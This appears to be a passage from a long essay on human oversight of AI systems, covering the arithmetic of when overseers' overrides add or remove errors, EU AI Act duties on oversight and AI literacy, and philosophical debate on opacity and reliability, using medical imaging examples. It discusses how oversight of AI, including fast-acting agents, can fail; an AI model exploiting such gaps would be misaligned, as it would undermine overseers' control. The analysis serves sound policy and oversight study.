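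The difference is large in the example. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses the standard version of the theory to model how people respond to AI advice, though it counts accepting correct advice as a "hit". That version assumes a person's evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right outputs and one for wrong ones. On that assumption, unless she became more sensitive, our overseer would do best to reject only the outputs she was very sure were wrong. She would then correct about six of the 50 errors and spoil about three right answers, leaving 47 errors.

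Caution would stop the overseer from doing harm but also make her nearly useless. To halve the number of errors, she would need to be much better at telling wrong answers from right ones. For example, she could catch 64% of the errors while rejecting only 0.7% of the right answers.

### When some errors cost more than others

Errors in medicine and many other fields do not all cost the same. Let W be the cost of leaving a wrong output in place and R the cost of overriding a right one. Overriding then reduces the total cost if:

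H × e × W > F × (1 − e) × R

The table shows the highest false-alarm rate at which an overseer who catches 60% of errors breaks even.

| System's error rate | Equal costs | Leaving a wrong output costs 10 times as much | Overriding a right output costs 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.2% | 31.6% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 6.1% | 0.06% |

If each wrong output from the system does ten times as much harm as each error the overseer introduces, the overseer who raised the number of errors from 50 to 115 is worth having. Total harm falls from 500 units to 295, because the 30 errors she corrects would have done far more harm than the 95 she introduces. But if the system's error rate is 1%, she would still make things worse, raising total harm from 100 units to 139.

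Whether it is worse to wrongly accept a system's output or to wrongly overrule it can depend on what the output is. Suppose that missing a bleed is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and that a radiologist catches 60% of the Geneva software's errors. About a quarter of the software's flags were wrong. Rejecting a correct flag means missing a bleed, so she must reject fewer than about 2% of the correct flags for her rejections to do more good than harm. About 3% of the scans that the software did not flag contained a bleed. Wrongly suspecting a bleed in one of the others causes only a false alarm, so she could do this in up to about 19% of them before the false alarms outweighed the bleeds she found. She should therefore need much stronger evidence to dismiss a flag than to suspect a bleed that the software has missed.

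Checking takes time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a case in which looking up one fact takes three minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours. A full check takes 27 minutes, so it saves time only if more than 4.5% of the drafts contain an error. In the paper's test, an AI model acting as the reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup but needed nine lookups to catch them all.

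The overseer's task is harder when an output can take more than two values. If she rejects one of twenty possible diagnoses, she still has to find the right one, and replacing one wrong diagnosis with another is no improvement. A false alarm does less damage, though, if a rejection only sends the case to a second doctor. The calculation also assumes that people agree about which outputs are wrong. They may not agree when the concern is fairness, and the overseer's knowledge of the relevant norms then determines what she counts as an error.

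### What happens as systems improve

So far, the detection rate has stayed at 60% however good the system is, but in practice it may fall. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare targets, so verifying a system's outputs can take more resources as the system gets better. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026), people's ability to catch false matches fell by more than half at the strictest security setting. The remaining errors were probably also harder to see, since that setting removes the pairs of faces that look least alike.

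If the overseer's detection rate fell to 30% for a system with a 1% error rate, and missed errors and false alarms were equally harmful, the overseer would break even only with a false-alarm rate below 0.3%. A hospital that buys better software may therefore need more knowledgeable overseers, or may have to replace case-by-case overrides with other forms of oversight.

It could also choose more carefully which cases the overseer reviews. Sterz and colleagues mention systems that act alone when only one answer is plausible and pass the case to a person when several are. Suppose such a method selected 100 of the 1,000 outputs in the example, and these contained 30 of the 50 errors. With her original detection rate of 60% and false-alarm rate of 10%, the overseer would correct 18 errors and spoil seven right answers. The total number of errors would fall from 50 to 39 instead of rising to 115.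 The gain depends on how well the method finds errors, and the overseer would not see the 20 errors it missed. Her detection rate might also be lower on the selected cases if they were unusually difficult.

To apply any of this, a hospital would have to know its overseers' detection and false-alarm rates as well as the software's error rate. To be 95% confident that a radiologist's false-alarm rate was below 0.6%, it would have to see her judge about 500 correct outputs without wrongly rejecting one. Over that many outputs, software with a 1% error rate would make only about five errors, far too few to estimate what share she catches. The hospital could plant more errors, but she might then catch a larger share than she does on an ordinary night, because errors would no longer be rare.

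## What does the law require an overseer to understand?

The AI Act lists what an overseer must be in a position to know and do, but it sets no detection rate or false-alarm rate for overseers. It divides the work of putting overseers in that position between providers and deployers. The provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, such as the maker of the haemorrhage software. The deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital. Their main duties concern high-risk systems, which include AI in many regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for sensitive purposes, such as hiring or border control.

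### Five things an overseer must be able to do

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Its fourth paragraph lists what a system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Point | The overseer must be able to | Mainly demands |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, monitor it, and detect and address anomalies | Knowledge |
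| (b) | remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output (automation bias) | Knowledge |
| (c) | interpret its output correctly | Knowledge |
| (d) | decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Power |
| (e) | intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt | Power |

The word "relevant" limits point (a). A radiologist would need to know that the haemorrhage software misses many purely subdural bleeds, but probably not what each layer of the network computes. She would also need to know roughly how the software normally performs, because point (a) mentions "unexpected performance", which she could not recognise otherwise.

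Point (b) concerns the overseer's awareness of her own bias. It may achieve the least of the three, since a person can know about a bias and still have it. Point (c) is more demanding because the overseer must interpret the system's output correctly. For instance, the radiologist must know whether the software analysed the scan at all to interpret a missing flag correctly.

A hospital could largely meet points (d) and (e) with a button that dismisses a flag and a procedure for switching the software off, but the radiologist would still need to know when to use them. The two kinds of demand roughly match the causal power and epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues require, but Article 14 does not mention their condition of fitting intentions. It also does not explicitly require the overseer to know how to assess the case itself, for example by reading a CT scan.

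The Act adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

### Who has to supply the knowledge

Much of the overseer's knowledge of the system has to come from the provider. Article 13 requires instructions for use that are complete, correct and comprehensible to deployers. They must describe the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy, and the oversight measures. The provider has to describe performance on particular groups of people only "when appropriate", and features that help explain an output only "where applicable", so a system that gives no reasons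 for its outputs can still comply.

The haemorrhage software's instructions should presumably include a warning about a known weakness in detecting subdural bleeds. They could not include the share of flags that will be right at a particular hospital, so the hospital would have to work that out from its own cases.

Article 26 requires the hospital, as deployer, to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", as well as support. The medical knowledge that Article 14 leaves out naturally falls under competence. The hospital must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls, normally for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

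Article 4 is broader and weaker. It covers all AI systems and concerns "AI literacy", the skills and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. Until July 2026, it required providers and deployers to ensure "to their best extent" that staff had sufficient literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, requires only measures to "support the development" of literacy, without obliging anyone to guarantee any individual's level. Lawmakers cited the burden on smaller companies as one reason for the change.

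The change may matter less in practice than it seems. Even the old wording did not require employers to measure what their staff knew, according to guidance from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor. The European Commission did warn at the time that asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, still sees a legal risk in doing too little. In *AI literacy*, it advises organisations to keep training records because a lack of literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if someone is harmed.

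### When the duties apply, and where the standards stand

Article 4 has applied since February 2025, but the duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation postponed them, partly because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the rules. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring.
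- 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I, which include medical devices.

Medical software such as the haemorrhage tool would normally belong to the second group. By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where existing product laws give equivalent protection, and it can limit Articles 13 and 14, but not Article 26, for those products.

The Act also exempts systems already on the market before the relevant date, including new copies of the same model, unless their design changes significantly after that date. A private clinic could therefore buy haemorrhage software in 2029 that never had to meet Article 14, if the vendor first sold that model in the EU before August 2028 and had not significantly changed it. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

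Standards matter because Article 14 is so general. At the Commission's request, European standards bodies are turning the Act's requirements into technical specifications. Providers do not have to follow them, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, authorities must presume that a system that meets it complies with the law unless they can prove otherwise.

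The first standard written for the Act covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates the standard's listing to 14 October 2026. The standard on human oversight is less advanced. DIN, Germany's standards institute, published the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in August and invited comments until 7 October.

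### Was a human involved, or was the oversight effective?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. This right has exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but the person can then ask for a human to intervene, give their own point of view and contest the decision.

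Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a bank employee considers an applicant's credit score and then decides, it does not apply, even if she had no means of recognising a wrong score. Regulators and judges have narrowed this gap. EU data protection authorities say that a token gesture is not enough, and that the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

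Article 14 of the AI Act, by contrast, requires that a system allow a person to oversee it effectively, not just take part. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Cornelia Kutterer suggests that organisations take cues from the GDPR when planning their oversight. This is reasonable advice about procedure, but complying with Article 22 of the GDPR would not show that an organisation's staff could catch errors.

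The GDPR does have one advantage over Article 14 of the AI Act, because it gives people a chance to express their own point of view. That chance could have helped the American patient whose risk score included her pet's medicine. Article 14 gives the people affected by a system no comparable way to provide information the overseer lacks.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, is more specific about training. It requires federal departments to rate each system's likely impact from level I to level IV and to train employees in the system's design, function and implementation well enough to review, explain and oversee it. From level III, employees must complete courses and a human must make the final decision. At level IV, the courses recur and the department must have a way to verify that employees have completed them, although completing a course does not guarantee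 that an employee understands the system. The directive requires knowledge of a system's design, which Article 14 does not mention, and verification of training, which Article 4 does not require.

### Understanding a network and understanding a colleague

One objection to point (a) is that "understand" cannot mean the same thing for a network with billions of parameters (the numbers it learns in training) as it does for a colleague. A senior radiologist who knows that a trainee missed a faint bleed can expect him to miss fainter ones, and can ask him what he was thinking. Her experience of people is a poor guide to software like the Geneva tool, which can make mistakes that radiologists ordinarily would not.

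A defender of the Act can reply that Article 14 requires overseers to understand only a system's capacities and limitations, which they can learn from tests. A doctor can know what a drug does, and whom it harms, without knowing how it works. Article 13 fits this reading, since it requires only enough transparency for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. According to a recital in the Act's preamble, however, deployers should be able to "understand how the AI system works". Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties of their own, so the narrower reading is probably correct.

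On that reading, an overseer can comply by learning the limitations testers have found. This would do little to help her with a failure nobody has seen before, although under point (a) she is also supposed to detect unexpected performance.

### Following an AI agent as it acts

One objection to Article 14 is that it assumes a person can make sense of an AI system's behaviour as it happens. An overseer may be unable to tell in time that an AI agent is about to do harm. Suppose an agent screens job applications for a large employer, and in a few minutes it reads hundreds of files, looks up the applicants and sends out rejections. Each step may look fine on its own, and a person could not read the record as fast as the agent produces it.

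Article 14 is more flexible than this suggests. It requires oversight to be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it does not require anyone to watch every action. DIN's draft provides for retrospective review and intervention after an alert, as well as continuous monitoring. It also has a clause on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible.

Retrospective review might work for the job applications, because the employer can reopen a rejected one. It is much less useful for actions that nobody can undo, such as a payment to a fraudster. In those cases, an overseer who cannot follow the agent has the power in point (e) without the knowledge to use it. The provider would have to limit the agent instead, for instance by requiring approval before it sends money.

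### Does anyone check that overseers understand?

Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to understand a system, and a provider might meet this requirement with an excellent manual even if nobody reads it. Article 26 partly closes this gap by requiring deployers to choose overseers who have the necessary competence. Nobody has to guarantee a level of AI literacy under Article 4, but that does not obviously weaken the Article 26 duty. A hospital could therefore be in breach if it assigned oversight to someone who did not understand the software, however good the manual was.

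But Article 26 does not specify how much competence an overseer needs or how to check for it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says it is hard to define when overseers sufficiently understand a system's limitations or recognise their own automation bias, and predicts that tests of compliance will be complex. A quiz on the manual would be easy to give, but it would not show whether a radiologist can tell a wrong flag from a right one. Measuring that directly could take hundreds of cases for each radiologist. DIN's draft includes a clause on testing for automation bias, so some form of testing may become common among providers who follow the standard.

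### Can oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and government, surveyed 41 policies and raised the more basic objection that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require, such as judging how good an algorithm's advice is and overriding it in the right cases. If that is true, the policies can do harm as well as fail to help, because they create a false sense of security that lets agencies adopt faulty or controversial algorithms that would otherwise be hard to defend. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to be watching.

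Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one for that kind of decision at all and to present evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case and approve or reject it.

This criticism applies less to the AI Act than to a law that relied on oversight alone. Article 14 directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality. A provider therefore can't excuse an inaccurate system by pointing to the person who supervises it. Green's doubts about human ability also apply less to jobs like reading head scans, where the overseer can check the output for herself.

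Still, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires evidence before deployment that the overseers reduce errors, and Green considers that evidence most important. The defence also depends on the Act's other requirements being in force. A system that went on sale before the deadline may never have to meet them if its design does not change.

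## Is a record of reliability enough, or must the overseer understand how the system works?

On the narrower reading of the AI Act, an overseer can learn what she needs to know about a system from its test results. Philosophers disagree about whether this is enough. Some argue that a doctor can be justified in believing a reliable system's output even if nobody can explain how the system reached it. Others reply that she can't tell from a good record whether the output on her screen is one of the system's mistakes.

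### What makes a system opaque

Discussions of this question usually start with Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, which Durán and Formanek (2018) analyse in detail in *Grounds for trust*. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. Durán and Formanek take these to be the steps that justify the result. The process is essentially opaque to her if human limits make it impossible for her ever to know them all.

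Opacity in this sense depends on the person. A programmer who knows a processor's circuits could justify every step of a short program that prints "hello world", so that program is not opaque to her. A longer program can be opaque to her, either because the machine produces and discards the steps too quickly for her to see them or because the complete list of steps is too long for her to check. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, adds that the person responsible for a decision must be able to follow the steps in time. Even if an engineer could reconstruct them by next week, the flag would still be opaque to the radiologist tonight.

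An overseer with enough time to check every step might still not understand the system. A weather simulation takes far more steps than anyone could check, but a meteorologist knows what its numbers stand for, such as the air pressure over Geneva. In a neural network, she could look up any value and still not know what it represents, if it represents anything. *AI as an Epistemic Technology* mentions that some philosophers call this "representational opacity". Even a network small enough to work through by hand could have it. The haemorrhage software is opaque in both ways, since it has too many steps to follow and its internal values have no obvious meaning.

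*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) discusses the researcher Jenna Burrell's distinction between three sources of opacity: secrecy, a lack of technical training, and the scale and character of machine learning itself. Vendor disclosure and technical training could remove the first two, but the third makes a system opaque even to the engineers who built it.

### The case for reliability

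Durán and Formanek accept that most scientific computing is essentially opaque to people and argue that they can be justified in believing the results anyway. Their view, "computational reliabilism", develops the idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, who proposed that idea, compares such a process to a good espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, the next cup will probably be good too, whereas a lucky cup from a bad machine promises nothing. For computers, the principle is roughly:

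If a person believes p because of a computational process m, and m is reliable, then she is justified in believing p.

Durán and Jongsma apply this to an imaginary system that calculates chemotherapy doses. If the system is reliable, medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right, even though they cannot follow the calculation.

Goldman's theory does not require anyone to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do require reasons for trusting the methods that support a claim of reliability, although they admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. They list four sources of evidence:

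- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that a program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it, and validation compares its results with the world.
- **Robustness.** Researchers build several different models and see whether they give the same result. Two very different simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy, for example, agreed closely on when it would peak.
- **A history of successes and failures.** Techniques that have worked before lend some support to the programs that use them.
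- **Expert knowledge.** Experts choose the assumptions and judge which results are plausible. Durán and Formanek consider this weak evidence by itself, because experts can be idiosyncratic.

Durán and Formanek wrote about simulations, and not all of this evidence transfers easily to machine learning. Agreement between models is weaker evidence of reliability if they learned from similar examples, and Fang and colleagues found 138 head scans that six models all got wrong. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes human-AI complementarity as a further indicator of reliability. A hospital that used this indicator would want a record of how its radiologists perform with the software and a record of how the software performs alone.

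Computational reliabilism requires more than a high score. *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) discusses a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs and reported a score of 0.954 on a standard measure. This means that, given one photograph from each group, the network would pick out the criminal's about 95% of the time, though Durán treats the score as about 95% accuracy. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels at random, accuracy fell to 48%, so the network had apparently found a real difference between the two sets of photographs.

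Durán denies that this justifies anyone in believing that a particular person is a criminal. Whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network used only facial features. A critic could object that Durán defines a reliable algorithm as one whose outputs are mostly true, so a network that sorted strangers correctly would count as reliable whatever it measured. The best reply is probably that 1,850 photographs cannot show that the network would sort strangers correctly. Durán understands reliability as a tendency to be right over an appropriate range of cases, and a past score is only one piece of evidence for that tendency.

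Computational reliabilism therefore requires the people who vouch for a system to know how developers chose the data and concepts, and how other experts received the results. But the radiologist need not know any of this for her own belief to be justified. Suppose two radiologists see identical screens, but one is using a reliable tool and the other a tool that has stopped working. Only the first has a justified belief, yet neither can tell whether her own tool is reliable. Finding that out is a large part of an overseer's job, and this kind of justification does not by itself equip her to do it.

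### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Medicine offers a more practical argument for relying on results. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019, in a passage Alvarado quotes, that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have also used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. If patients can reasonably take these drugs, it seems inconsistent to reject an accurate AI system because nobody can explain it.

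London also thinks that medical theories are often less trustworthy than test results. For example, surgeons used to remove as much breast tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, because theory predicted that this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Doctors who insisted on a plausible explanation would have kept performing the surgery and harming patients needlessly.

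London asks for more narrowly empirical evidence than Durán does. Developers should test a system on the exact task it will perform, using data from varied settings, and then compare it with ordinary care in trials that measure patient outcomes. Hospitals should use it only for that task and keep auditing it.

The restriction to one task matters because an accurate prediction can be dangerous when used for a different task. One neural network, trained to predict which pneumonia patients would die, rated people with asthma as lower risk than other patients. They did die less often, but only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the scores to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma.

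Critics of opaque AI see this as proof that someone must be able to inspect what a system has learned. London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die under ordinary care, and that nobody should have expected it to identify who needed care most. Testing whether it could identify those patients would have exposed the problem, but only if someone had thought to run that test. Seeing how the network treated asthma could have alerted people who hadn't thought of it.

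### What experts expect of one another

Alvarado replies that whether people accept an unexplained association depends on who is talking to whom. A patient may take a pill without asking how it works, but a doctor who consults a radiologist expects reasons. Alvarado adds that many well-informed patients also want reasons, except in an emergency, and that defenders of opaque AI often treat every situation as an emergency by stressing the lives it could save.

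The University of Oregon's *UO data ethicist cautions against overreliance on algorithms* describes a comparison with pigeons, which people can quickly train to detect cancerous masses on X-rays. Alvarado does not think this is a reason to get rid of radiologists. A pigeon with an excellent record could signal that a mass was cancerous, but nobody could ask it whether an old scar had misled it. *Critical Engagement* makes a related argument that transparency could let doctors assess a system's reasons as they would another person's and revise their own judgements accordingly.

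Defenders of opaque systems can answer that human experts are opaque too. An experienced radiologist may recognise a tumour at once and invent the explanation afterwards. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran makes a similar comparison in a comment on Schliesser's essay, and Schliesser agrees that relying on language models and relying on human experts involve the same kind of opacity. Another commenter objects that people have far more experience of judging other people, and that experts go through training and peer review. This seems a fair reason to treat the two differently, but it has more to do with the evidence that experts are reliable than with their ability to explain their judgements.

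Alvarado also doubts that grounds for trust carry over from one technology to another, since good reasons to trust a method are not automatically good reasons to trust a new tool derived from it. This weakens arguments based on past successes. A hospital, for example, could not infer much about new haemorrhage software from the success of similar networks on photographs. *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado, 2024) criticises the use of computational reliabilism to justify trust in machine learning.

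Another weakness in the comparison with drugs is that a lithium tablet has the same composition from year to year, whereas a vendor can update software overnight and a new scanner can change the images the software receives. Doctors also measure the lithium in a patient's blood rather than relying on the drug's record alone, because slightly too much is toxic. Lithium is a good precedent for using something without understanding its mechanism, so long as someone watches for signs of harm.

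### Beliefs that could easily have been false

Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, argue that a doctor who relies on an opaque system may lack knowledge even when the system is reliable. In their example, a doctor believes an AI system's prediction of the risk that a patient's breast cancer will return. He has evidence that the system is reliable, but they think that even if the prediction is true, he is only lucky to be right. Their argument depends on four features of the case: the system is opaque, it could malfunction, the doctor cannot check its output, and the stakes are high.

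Many philosophers use a "safety" condition to exclude this kind of luck. In its ordinary form, the condition is that a person knows something only if she could not easily have been wrong about it while forming her belief in the same way. A belief can be very probably right and still fail this condition. Someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets has excellent grounds for believing that it will lose. Yet many philosophers deny that she knows this before the draw, because a slightly different draw would make her ticket win.

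Schmidt and colleagues use their own version, Safety\*, which judges the doctor's belief relative to his perspective. Roughly reconstructed, their condition is that he knows the patient's risk only if his belief would be true in nearly all the situations that, for all he can tell, he might easily be in. Suppose the system is working perfectly tonight and nothing came close to going wrong, so his belief looks safe from the outside. If he couldn't tell tonight from a night when a faulty update had corrupted the predictions, then from his perspective he could still easily be wrong.

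On this test, an emergency doctor who believes the haemorrhage software's flag before anyone has read the scan doesn't know that the patient is bleeding, because too many flags are wrong. The absence of a flag is more often correct, but the doctor may be unable to tell whether the software cleared the scan or never received it. The software is just as opaque to the radiologist, but she can know that there is a bleed because she can check the scan and see it.

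The argument is therefore strongest for predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a cancer will return. It also supports other kinds of checking besides looking inside the system. A second test that would probably disagree if the prediction were wrong could make the doctor's belief safer without explaining anything.

Inspecting an algorithm's workings may not provide a check on it, because, as Durán and Jongsma point out, the programs that supposedly reveal those workings are usually opaque themselves. A doctor who trusts a heat map also has to trust the program that drew it. They conclude that transparency can add to the evidence of reliability but cannot replace that evidence. At one point they also call transparency necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism does not require it.

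One objection to Schmidt and colleagues' argument is that it seems to exclude too much. Doctors rely on MRI scanners and laboratory tests that they cannot explain or check on the spot, and they presumably learn something from them. A defender could reply that a faulty scanner usually produces a visibly faulty image, while a wrong prediction looks exactly like a right one. That reply addresses scanners but not laboratory tests, which can also give plausible numbers that are wrong.

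Another objection is that high stakes should not affect what someone knows. If a researcher used the same system on old records, with the same evidence of its reliability, it would be odd to say that she knew the patients' risks and the doctor did not. Durán and Jongsma suggest a different role for the stakes by distinguishing justification for believing a result from justification for acting on it. They imagine an algorithm that detects a premature baby's raised risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups could accept the prediction and still disagree about what to do.

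Even if doctors are usually right, it matters to oversight whether they are right by luck, because an overseer has to respond differently when an output is wrong. A doctor who would have believed a prediction whether or not it was correct cannot catch the system's mistakes, however few there are.

### A tool that is right 95% of the time

Averages can hide how likely a particular output is to be wrong. Suppose a tool is right in 95% of cases overall, but is much weaker on a tenth of them. Its results for 1,000 cases might look like this:

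| | Ordinary cases | Difficult cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 68% | 95% |
| Errors | 18 | 32 | 50 |

An overseer who knows only the overall figure should assign every output a 5% chance of being wrong, but the actual chance is 2% or 32%, depending on the kind of case. Another tool that was wrong 5% of the time on every kind of case would have the same overall record.

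Knowing which cases are difficult would change what the overseer should do. If she adds errors by checking every output, she could instead remove some by checking only the cases where the tool is weak, as in the earlier example of selective review.

The overall record can also become misleading when the patients change. If the hospital opened a trauma unit and the share of difficult cases rose from 10% to 30%, the tool's accuracy would fall to 89%, even though nobody had altered the software. Durán similarly argues that a system may be reliable only locally, and cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to local doctors' best judgement.

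A hospital can find a system's weaknesses by counting errors separately for different kinds of case, but someone has to guess which differences matter. The overseer must also be able to recognise a difficult case before she knows the answer. She can easily see that a patient is very old or that a scan is blurred. The Geneva software's weakness with purely subdural bleeds is harder to use, because she can't tell what type of bleed a scan shows until she has found the bleed. Knowing about the weakness still helps her decide where to look when the software hasn't flagged a scan.

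### Deferring while watching for warning signs

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) asks when people should defer to a system that is more accurate than human experts. One answer, "AI preemptionism", is that they should replace their own reasons with the system's output. If the system is right more often than they are, mixing in their own opinions is likely to make their judgments less accurate. The overseer described earlier, whose overrides added more errors than they removed, is an example.

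Lange rejects preemptionism, the view that a user should replace her own reasons with the system's output, partly because a system can lack information that its user has. Its accuracy may lead people to assume that its output already takes into account everything they know. The system also gives no sign of uncertainty when it is wrong, and a doctor who drops her own reasons in favour of an unexplained output is left with no reasons.

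On Lange's alternative, the output is a weighty reason to be considered along with the others. By default, the user defers to a system that has proved itself more reliable in the domain. She withholds or reconsiders her deference if:

- the question is outside the domain for which developers validated the system;
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
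- she has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

A radiologist might invoke these conditions if the patient was a child and the vendor had tested the software only on adults, or if the hospital had just found a run of missed bleeds. She might also know that the patient fell downstairs an hour ago, which the scan does not record. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) gives some reason to take such information seriously. In its experiment with professional radiologists, contextual information improved performance on average, but AI predictions did not.

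Lange's rule is closer to preemptionism than it first appears, because a user who notices none of the four warning signs defers. The rule therefore depends on her ability to notice them, which requires knowing what developers tested the system on and what information it uses. These things are easy enough to know when the software analyses only a scan. But if a language model has processed the patient's entire file, the doctor may be unable to tell whether it missed the fall or took it into account and gave it little weight, and this opacity makes the fourth condition hard to apply.

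The rule also has different implications for different people. The Geneva trainees outperformed the software, so they had no general reason to defer to it. An emergency doctor who rarely reads head scans might have such a reason. Lange thinks few current systems meet the requirements for justified deference, which include continuing checks of their reliability. Narrow medical imaging tools can come close to meeting them if they have gone through rigorous clinical testing and doctors have a way to question odd results.

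### What each oversight task requires

A hospital deciding whether to adopt or keep a tool mainly needs a record of the tool's reliability. It should compare patients' outcomes with and without the tool, preferably on its own patients, and repeat the comparison when the scanners or software change. An explanation of how the tool works would add little to a good comparison.

A record of reliability is less useful for rare disasters, because a system can pass many tests before one happens. Evidence about how developers built the system can help. Durán discusses the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software errors gave patients overdoses. Its developers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and no backup mechanism prevented an overdose. An inspector could have found all these faults before anyone was hurt.

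The radiologist who judges single cases needs to know where the tool tends to fail and to have some way to check its output. In an interview with Knowable Magazine, the radiologist Curtis Langlotz says that knowing a little about how these systems work helps people recognise when one may be misleading them. Some of that knowledge may be a skill that she cannot put into words. Stuart argues in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* that people who have learned to see tumours in X-rays have a kind of understanding even if they cannot describe their method. A radiologist could similarly learn to recognise the tool's doubtful flags, provided she regularly finds out which flags were wrong.

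Knowing how a system works is most valuable where there is no record of its reliability. Someone who knows that Babushkina's animal classifier identifies wolves by the snow behind them can predict that it will mistake a dog in the snow for a wolf, even if nobody has tested it on such a picture. Safety staff need this knowledge when they move a tool to a new setting and cannot wait for its errors to accumulate. Without it, they would have to test the tool on many kinds of cases and hope to include the ones it gets wrong.

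After an accident, investigators need to know how the system worked. Schliesser describes how they reconstruct an air crash from flight recorders and wreckage, and argues that the opacity of language models makes this kind of reconstruction much harder. Investigators may establish that a model's output contributed to a disaster but be unable to find out which instructions or internal states produced it. In aviation, according to the philosopher and turbine-failure specialist George Smith, being unable to rule out a possible cause can be reason enough to guard against it. Similarly, a hospital that could not discover why its software had missed a bleed might stop using it for every kind of scan that the unknown fault could affect, even though the hospital would lose help with many scans that the software would have classified correctly.

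## Does knowing more about a system help people catch its errors?

Someone who knows how a system works, or where it tends to fail, ought to be better at noticing when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this by giving people different kinds of knowledge about an AI system and counting how often they accept its correct outputs and reject its wrong ones. Researchers call it appropriate reliance when a person does both. A common failure is automation bias, in which a person accepts an automated output instead of seeking and weighing evidence herself.

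People's accuracy can improve without their getting better at catching errors. Suppose an AI system answers yes-or-no questions and is right 75% of the time. If people accept 70% of its answers and reverse the rest, without distinguishing right from wrong, they will be right 60% of the time. If they start accepting 80%, just as indiscriminately, they will be right 65% of the time. The five-point gain comes only from accepting more of the system's answers. If the system were right 40% of the time, the same change would lower their accuracy from 46% to 44%. To tell whether people have become better at catching errors, researchers have to measure separately how often they accept the system's right answers and how often they accept its wrong ones.

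### Explanations of an output

Explanation methods give people reasons along with an output. Some show which features of the input affected the output most, some show similar cases, and others describe a small change to the input that would have led to a different output. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 33 studies of such explanations, all of which measured the share of decisions people got right.

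The tasks varied too much for Haag to average percentage points, so the analysis uses a standardised difference:

g = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy without them) ÷ standard deviation of accuracy

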